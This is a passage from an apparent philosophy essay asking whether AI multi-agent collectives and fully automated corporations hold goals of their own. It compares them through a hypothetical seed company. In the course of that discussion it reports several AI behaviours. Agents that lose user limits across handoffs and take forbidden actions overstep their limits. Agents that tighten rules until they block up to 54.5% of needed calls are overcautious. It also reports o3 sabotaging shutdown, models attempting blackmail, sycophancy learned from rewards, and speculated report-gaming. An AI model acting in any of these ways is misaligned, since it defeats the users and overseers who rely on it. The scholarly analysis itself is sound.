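When Sol filled every role, the user's limit failed to reach the worker intact in almost half the tasks. The workers mostly stayed within the limit anyway because of how OpenAI had trained them, so the collective appeared to respect it. The loss became visible when Nano replaced Sol as the worker. The first team's good conduct therefore came largely from training rather than from the user's instruction, and counting violations alone would not have shown this.

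The all-Nano team had the opposite problem. Its workers nearly always received the limit but still crossed it in 9.4% of tasks. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for the loss of a constraint's "operational force". This can happen while the words are still in the prompt, so a limit can be present in the collective without affecting what the collective does.

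The comparison of peers and hierarchies is also some evidence about what happens without a lead, since peer networks finished most of the work with no overall supervisor. However, their designers built them to run that way. A hierarchy that loses its lead mid-task could do much worse, because its workers may never have seen the user's request.

### Deleting and restoring an instruction

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an instruction is deleted. In each of its 1,296 main trials, a reviewer with full information correctly identifies something that must happen before the work can continue. Another step produces a handoff, and a separate agent acts on it without seeing the original rules. In one case, the reviewer notes that nobody has approved the release of a confidential summary. The handoff describes the missing approval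 as a formality, and the last agent asks to send the summary.

The requirement in the reviewer's finding kept its force in every trial when the experimenters passed the finding on directly. It lost its force in 76.7% of trials when the handoff left the problem for someone else to handle later, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement more often, in 97.2% of trials, but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%.

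Sun and colleagues then took 64 damaged handoffs, ran each in two ways, and restored the missing information. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Evidently, the last agent would have respected the requirement all along if the text had stated it as a requirement. When they instead left the handoffs damaged but told the agent to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%.

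Either remedy would satisfy an operator who looked only at the results, but they put the limit in different places. With the repaired handoff, the user's particular requirement guides the action. The general reminder produces nearly the same conduct through a habit of checking that would be the same whatever the user had asked for.

The limit can also sit outside the agents. In one defence that Xu and colleagues tested, a separate program turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool and checks that rule whenever an agent tries to use the tool. The program works like a company's finance office, which refuses an improper payment even if the manager who requested it has never read the policy. This defence reduced reserved actions in every set of models and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 points. When the agents had to pass the rules down the chain themselves, they made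 the rules stricter at each step, until they were blocking up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required.

These studies suggest that different parts of one task specification can end up in different places. If the seed collective resembles the hierarchies Xu and colleagues tested, "keep 95% of the collection able to germinate" probably steers the lead and, through the lead's subgoals, the workers. But if the operator adds "buy nothing from outside the region without asking me", that restriction may stop steering anything after the first handoff. The evidence that the goal steers the collective is weaker than the evidence that the restriction gets lost, because it consists mainly of completed work. Xu and colleagues never changed the task midway, so they did not test whether the hierarchies would have adapted.

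### Design objectives and an agent's goals

An agent can also fail to adopt an objective as its own goal before any operator is involved. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished an agent's *design objectives*, what people or evolution selected or designed it to do well at, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. An ant helps maintain an elaborate colony because evolution gave it the right instincts, but it has no idea of the colony's needs. Ngo noted that an AI system could similarly trade stocks well without understanding how its trades affect society.

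Arbel and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment which shows that a trained program can learn something other than its design objective. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a video game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The design objective was to get the coin, but the program had learned something else that had always led to the coin in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

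The program had the wrong goal from the start, if it had a goal at all, so this is not drift. Butlin allows for such cases when he says that a trained system's goal may differ from the one its developers wanted. The agents at the seed store could have a similar history. Their developers tried to train them to carry out instructions, but may instead have trained them to produce work that looks finished. In ordinary conditions it is hard to tell which they learned, just as it is hard to tell whether a company wants healthy seed or healthy-looking reports.

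### The argument from failed assignment

If someone can assign an objective to a system and the objective can fail to become its goal, it may seem to follow that the system's goals are a real matter of fact. One can set out the reasoning like this:

1. An operator can assign an objective to a system that does not acquire it as a goal.
2. The operator's wishes and words may be exactly the same when the assignment fails as when it succeeds.
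3. So whether the system has the assigned goal depends on something other than the operator's wishes and words.
4. So there is a fact about what the system's goal is.

The first three steps are strong, and they count against the view that an AI system's goals simply are its operator's. Popa holds that the goals of AI systems belong to people, and she could describe the CoinRun program as a tool that failed to serve its makers' goal. That description is true, but to explain why the program ran to the right, one has to look at what it learned rather than at its makers' goal.

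The last step is a stronger claim, because an assignment can also fail when the recipient has no goals. If I tell a rock to roll uphill, it stays put, but not because it wants something else. We can rule out this explanation only if the system does something else and does it flexibly. The CoinRun program does this to some extent, since it gets past new obstacles as it moves right. A hierarchy that loses track of the user's limits but still completes the work provides similar evidence.

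Even then, the system may have no single goal. The CoinRun program might be heading for the end wall, moving right, or doing whatever finishes a level. Further experiments, such as placing a wall in the middle of a level, could exclude some of these descriptions, but several might fit every result. Dennett would then say there was nothing more to know. It would still be true that the program was not seeking the coin, so we can know that a system lacks a particular goal even when there is no complete answer about which goal it has.

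Measuring drift requires only this more modest claim. Arike and colleagues say that they take Dennett's intentional stance and make no claims about what goes on inside the models. Their scores measure how far an agent departs from an assigned goal, not which goal it has acquired. In one setting they also asked the agents to state their goals, and those that had strayed furthest were the most likely to state a wrong one. Menon and colleagues found that after the prompt changed, models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one perfectly. This makes it natural to ascribe a definite goal to each model, although the simulation offered only two goals.

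In practice, it may be unclear whether an assignment has failed. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators have no agreed criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. If the seed collective stops testing vetch for a season, it may be saving money for crops in greater danger, as the operator would want, or it may have lost sight of part of the collection. Telling which requires knowing what the collective's present dispositions would lead it to do if the money came back, particularly what the lead would do, and what the operator meant by "the collection".

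The third step matters most for assigned objectives. If the system's own makeup explains why some assignments fail, it also explains why others succeed. When the target does steer the collective, that is as much a fact about the collective as the program's tendency to run right is a fact about the program, and the operator's having chosen the target is not enough reason to dismiss it. Functionalists and etiologists can both accept this.

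### The claim that AI agents already have goals of their own

Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, write that "AI agents already promote goals of their own". By a goal they mean whatever best explains and predicts an agent's behaviour, and they do not claim that the agents are conscious. They want the law to be able to deter AI agents directly, through penalties that obstruct those goals.

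The first of their two main reasons concerns where an agent's goals come from. When a user asks an agent to organise a poetry reading, the agent's goals come from its training data, the two kinds of reward it received, the system prompt, the user's prompt and its surroundings. These sources are vague and often conflict, so the resulting goals are not a copy of what any person wanted. The agent also has to choose a venue and a guest list, and often nobody reviews its choices.

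Their other reason is that AI systems have done things nobody requested. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users and encouraged dangerous ideas, because flattery had earned rewards. Leading models sometimes attempted blackmail in simulations that put their goals in conflict. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. It did so less often when the researchers changed the instruction from allowing "yourself" to be shut down to allowing "the machine" to be shut down.

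These cases are good evidence that an AI system can pursue something its makers and users did not intend, but weaker evidence that it has stable goals. A model whose resistance to shutdown depends on a pronoun might be protecting itself, or it might be interpreting its instructions differently each time. The flattery could be a habit strengthened by rewards, with no goal represented in the model. Arbel and colleagues can accept these doubts more easily than List could, because their argument requires only that an AI system's behaviour respond to penalties and rewards.

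A goal can be an agent's own even when people want the agent to have it. Arbel and colleagues agree, since they count the helpfulness and honesty that Anthropic tries to instil in its model Claude as Claude's own goals. By the same reasoning, an agent that adopts the seed target exactly as the operator meant it has a goal of its own, just as an agent that resorts to blackmail does. The misbehaviour is useful evidence because it is easier to see that a goal is in the agent when no person shares it.

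Most of their evidence is about single models. They treat it as an open problem whether a model that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home network is one agent or seventeen, and they propose to draw the boundaries around entities that pursue a coherent set of goals. On that approach, the members' goals can be evidence against the group having a goal. If each worker at the seed store mainly pursues a good rating for its own subtask, and the germination rate falls whenever the two conflict, the seed store may contain several agents and no collective that has the target. If the workers give up easy ratings to keep the seed alive, it makes more sense to count them as one agent.

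## Whether human members make the corporation different from the AI collective

The seed company has human members and the AI collective does not. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that this is why companies can be morally responsible for what they do and today's machines cannot. He thinks the two are alike in most other respects. People create both for their own purposes and leave the company or machine to work out how to achieve them.

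### Courtenage's comparison of design with manipulation

On Courtenage's account, an agent is responsible for an action only if the agent controls it, aims at it and knows what harm will follow. He thinks machines can meet the last two conditions. A machine's memory and databases can serve as beliefs and desires, and its developers can write a concept of harm into its rules or let it learn one from examples. He therefore accepts that a machine can have goals, but doubts that it controls its actions.

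In one of his cases, a schemer wants a woman to suffer, and secretly makes sure that another man can do only things that hurt her. The man chooses to empty her bank account. He may still be responsible, because he may have done exactly what he wanted. If the schemer instead tampers with the man's mind so that he cannot conceive of leaving her alone, the man is not responsible. Robert Kane uses the term *covert nonconstraining control* for this kind of influence, in which the victim does what he wants but somebody else has arranged for him to want it.

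Courtenage thinks every artificial entity starts out in the victim's position:

1. Designers give an artificial entity a goal and a way of pursuing it, because otherwise they could not be sure of getting what they want from it.
2. The design settles what the entity wants and how it chooses, much as covert manipulation does to a person.
3. Manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility if it is total.
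4. A company's human members have wills that its design did not set, and those wills form part of the company's will.
5. A machine has no such members.
6. So design excuses machines but does not excuse companies.

The fourth step relies on *supervenience*. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if those attitudes cannot change unless something about the members changes. A company's board can adopt an environmental policy because the people on it care about rivers, whatever the founders intended. A machine has administrators, supervisors and users, but Courtenage calls their relation to it mere "association". When they rewrite its program, they exercise their own free will, but their will does not become part of the machine's.

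Courtenage considers two ways a machine might escape its design without human help, the first of which is randomness. Floridi and Sanders, who write about the morality of artificial agents, think such agents are free partly because they are not deterministic. If the seed collective picked a grower at random, Courtenage would say it did not intend to pick that grower. A manager who tosses a coin is responsible for the result because she decided to toss it, whereas the collective's designers made that decision for the collective. Randomness also selects only among options the design already allows.

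The other way is self-modification. A computer virus can rewrite itself to get past antivirus software, and a cleverer program might review its own goals. But Courtenage points out that the program has to judge each change by some standard, and that this standard comes from the original design. If the program changes the standard too, it does so by an earlier one, so its standards always trace back to the designers.

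Courtenage concedes that a design may be too weak to count as manipulation if it gives a robot only a general direction. His example is a robot that engineers build to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave to learn from happy people how to do that. He compares this with the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can be free despite their teachers' influence, as long as that influence is weak enough. He does not say where the threshold is. But if a machine's design could be weak enough, having human members would be only one way of escaping a design. An AI collective whose operator asked it simply to look after some seed would be nearer the threshold than one with a target of 95%.

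### How much freedom the members bring

The third step is hard to accept as it stands. In Mele's story, the dean's brainwashers changed Beth's values but left her talent alone. Their manipulation was therefore not total, yet Mele denies that she is autonomous. Courtenage could reply that they took over everything that mattered to her choice. But then a company's members would also have to give it freedom in what matters to its choice. A technician's freedom to dislike vetch does not give the seed company any freedom over its target.

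The AI collective also has components that its operator did not design. A developer trained the models, and in the experiments by Xu and colleagues that training sometimes kept workers within a limit that was no longer in their instructions. The operator's design therefore does not fully determine what the collective does. Courtenage could answer that the models were still designed, by the developer instead of the operator. That is a fair answer, but it requires the company's members to be agents that nobody designed. Anyone who thinks that Mele's Ernie is responsible, although a goddess planned him from the start, will see no reason for this requirement.

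### List's use of the same difference

List notices the same difference between groups and machines. Human beings are part of a group agent, but typically they only cause an AI system to exist and run. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is switched on. List concludes that AI systems could become more autonomous than group agents.

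Because a company's attitudes depend so closely on its members, a sceptic may suspect that the company's agency is nothing more than theirs. List responds with mathematical results showing that a group often cannot stay rational if it settles each question by counting its members' opinions on that question alone, as the directors with the warehouse discovered. The group's attitudes therefore depend on its members' attitudes in a more complicated way than a vote on each point.

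List has no such theorem for an AI system and thinks he does not need one. The collective carries on unchanged if its operator loses interest in seed but types nothing, whereas a company loses interest if its directors and staff all do and act accordingly.

Having no human members makes the AI collective independent of people, but it does not show that the collective is an agent distinct from its own AI agents, on which its attitudes presumably supervene. The same question arises for the corporation and its members.

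### The premise that divides them

Courtenage and List agree that humans are members of the corporation but not of the AI collective. Courtenage adds the premise that an agent is not free if its designers determined what it wants and designed every part of it. If he is right, the corporation can still be free because its designers did not design its human members, but the AI collective is not free. Without that premise, the human members are just other agents on whom the corporation depends, and the AI collective seems more independent because it has no such members.

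List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects the premise. He says that an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and desires.
- It sometimes has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its intentions make the difference to what it does.

None of these conditions concerns where the intentions came from. List observes that a judge who holds someone to a contract does not ask whether that person controlled everything that formed their character.

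The AI collective could meet the third condition if it ordered less seed when the target in its records fell to 90%. The second condition seems harder for a computer to meet, because the exact state of its circuits may determine what it does next. List replies that choice belongs to a higher level of description. "The lead is comparing two growers" is compatible with many different states of the circuits, some of which result in it choosing one grower and some the other, so both choices are open at the level where we describe the lead as an agent.

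Beth seems to meet List's conditions, which is their weakness. Her love of philosophy makes the difference to how she spends her day, and she could take a holiday if she wanted one. List allows that his conditions may need some fine-tuning, and a historical theorist would say they need it here. Courtenage complains that functional approaches like List's consider only what an observer can see, and so miss covert manipulation. That is not quite fair to List, who treats an observer's success as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. But his conditions do concern only the agent's present, so they leave out what happened to Beth in the past.

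The dispute leaves the collective's *having* the target untouched. Courtenage grants machines desires, and List does not make desires depend on their source.

### The company and the AI collective side by side

Human membership is one of several differences between the two seed-keepers.

| | Seed company | AI collective | Who treats the difference as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend the goal | Directors and stockholders together | The operator, or the collective if it may edit its own file | Mele, who asks whether an agent can shed a goal |
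| Whether components have ends apart from it | Yes, since employees have careers, families and opinions | Unclear, since training leaves dispositions that may not amount to ends | Courtenage, who requires members with wills of their own |
| How long it persists | Indefinitely, unless the charter sets an end date | Often until the job closes, though its files may last longer | Etiologists, who require a history of selection or learning |
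| How much is left to interpretation | A lot, because nobody can ask the founders what they meant | Less, while the operator is there to correct it | Courtenage, because of weak design, and Gudmunsen, because it affects whose decision is the source of an action |
| Who can end the entity | The board and a majority of stockholders | The operator | Organisational theorists, who tie purposes to self-maintenance |

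To a functionalist, these differences matter only if they change how the company or the collective works now. A short lifespan could matter, for instance, because a collective that exists for two hours has little chance to adapt.

Most of the differences also exist only because of how people usually set up companies and AI systems. If one woman is the seed company's only director and only stockholder, she can rewrite its purpose or dissolve it as easily as an operator can close a job. Conversely, an operator could pay for fifty years of computing and give up the power to edit the target or stop the work. The second row is an exception if only human beings can have wills of the kind Courtenage requires, because no change to the AI collective's rules or funding would supply them.

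### Replacing the company's people one at a time

One can isolate that row by changing the company's members and nothing else. Suppose the seed company consists of three directors, a manager, an accountant and seven technicians and engineers. Each month for a year, an AI agent takes over one person's duties, records and budget. The charter stays the same, and so do the stockholders. (Delaware law requires directors to be human, so the final steps would need a change in the law.)

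*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plausible order in which companies could automate their work. In the story, they automate management first and keep a human board and some human staff. Many automate the remaining physical jobs only when cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

In January, the manager leaves and an AI takes over her job. It orders barley seed when tests show that more is needed, and the directors read its reports as they used to read hers. Hardly anyone would say the company had stopped trying to keep its seed alive.

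When AIs replace some of a company's human members, the company can lose responsibility more easily than it loses its own goals. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, accepts that a group can act on its own goals but thinks it can be culpable only if it has some understanding of morality. An all-human company gets this understanding from its members, and a company with some AI members can still get it from the remaining people. But Storrs-Fox thinks the company is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action. Suppose the new manager hires a grower who poisons a river, and no human at the company has any say in choosing growers. The company may not be culpable, even with eleven people still on the payroll. If it then gives one of them the job of approving growers, it can be culpable for the next contract.

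On Storrs-Fox's view, a company can lose its culpability for one kind of decision in January and regain it in February, depending on where its people work rather than how many there are. Its goal need not change along with its culpability. The company wanted live seed when it hired the grower, whether or not anyone can blame it for what happened to the river.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot bear even part of the responsibility for what they do together with people. Others have suggested that a robot might share responsibility as a member of a hybrid group. But Mäkelä denies that even an all-human company is responsible in its own right, so in his view replacing its human members takes away no responsibility that the company itself had.

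By June, half the people at the seed company have gone. Storrs-Fox gives a good reason not to treat the remaining six as the real group agent and the target as theirs. The left-handed employees of a company are not a group agent, because they coordinate with one another only as part of the whole company. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not turn them into one. Likewise, the six people have no plan for the seed apart from the one they carry out with the machines.

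The replacements could still change what the company does. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on human, AI and mixed networks, mentions that people can become less engaged when bots enter a game. The remaining technicians might grow careless, assuming the software will catch their mistakes. Or the new accountant might cut the growers' budget to improve this year's figures. If the company then stopped responding to failing seed, it would have lost its goal, or at least its ability to pursue it. But hiring a bad human accountant could have had the same effect.

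### When the last person leaves

In December, an AI agent replaces the last human director. On Courtenage's account this is the decisive step, because the company no longer has a member whose will was not set by design. But if the last director came to one meeting a year and signed whatever the software put in front of him, his departure would change almost nothing about how the company made decisions. On this account, the company would still go from being responsible for its actions to being excused.

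Courtenage might point to the stockholders, who are still human and can vote on the charter. But if their votes make them members, the AI collective's operator, who can rewrite its target, seems to be a member too. Courtenage could reply that people are members only if their decisions are part of how the entity normally decides. On that test, an operator who approved every large order would belong to the collective, and stockholders who never voted would not belong to the company.

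Some philosophers have other reasons to think that the last human's departure matters. *Responsibility of Groups* describes human members as "intrinsically intentional agents", and holds that a group's attitudes are ones that people, primarily its members, collectively attribute to it. If AI agents cannot attribute attitudes, a company staffed only by AI agents has lost the main source of its attitudes. The company also no longer has any living parts, which gives organisational theorists a new reason to doubt that it has a purpose of its own.

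A corporation with no human members also has no conscious members, unless its AI agents are conscious. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites evidence that people call a robot free only if they assume it is conscious. Courtenage does not think consciousness is the issue. Young children are conscious, but we do not hold them responsible, and we boycott companies that pollute rivers even though we know the companies feel nothing.

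A gradual series like this cannot prove that the company keeps its goal. The company might lose the goal without losing it in any particular month, just as a man can go bald without any one hair making the difference. But someone who thinks the goal is gone by December should be able to explain why. They can't simply say that the people who wanted live seed have left, because many of those who left may never have wanted it. The technician, for example, counted sprouts for a salary. If the company had the goal while its members wanted other things, it had the goal because of how their work fitted together, and the AI agents' work may fit together in the same way.

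An etiologist can agree for a different reason, which is that the company's records still contain what it learned over the years about dryers and growers, and its new agents act on those records. The automated company may therefore have a goal that an AI collective assembled yesterday from the same models lacks. A functionalist who found that the two worked identically would treat them alike. Neither answer depends on whether the company once had human members.

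Ludwig would reject the question. He takes "the company ordered barley" to describe only people doing their jobs, so the company never had a goal to lose. But once the last person has left, he needs another account of who orders the barley. He can attribute the orders to the AI agents if they have intentions of their own. Otherwise, no one's intentions can explain the orders, and it becomes harder to avoid attributing goals to the company itself.

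### Fully automated corporations

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, discusses fully automated corporations as group agents and describes how they might differ from human ones. Large firms need many layers of managers because people can take in only so much information. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once, and so might need few layers or none. That could help the company keep to its purpose, since instructions can change at each layer.

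In the extreme case, every member would be a copy of the same base agent. Copies that saw the same evidence would tend to agree, so there might be few cases like the warehouse vote, where a group's judgement visibly differs from its members' judgements. Such cases are a common kind of evidence that a group has attitudes of its own, but their scarcity would not show that the group lacks them, because three human directors who always agree can also run a company.

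Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create a new kind of entity for AI agents to run, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would set up and own each A-corp, so that someone would be responsible for its actions, but its agents would do business without continuous human oversight. The A-corp would own the money and computing its agents needed. Arbel and colleagues predict that the agents in control would share these resources only with agents that had the same goals, so A-corps would become lasting entities with coherent goals.

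The goals in this prediction need not be the ones in the charter. Suppose the agents running an automated seed company cared mainly about producing reports that scored well, and admitted only agents that cared about the same thing. The company would become more coherent every year, but its goals would have less to do with seed. The 95% target would stop being the company's goal when it stopped guiding the orders, which might be long before or long after the last person left.

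A human owner who noticed could still step in. In *Looking back from 2041*, a few corporations eventually operate with no human control, even in theory. If the seed company became one of them and kept replacing its failing seed, List could call it more independent than any company with a human board. Courtenage could say that it was still carrying out its founders' design and no longer had anyone inside it who could want anything else.
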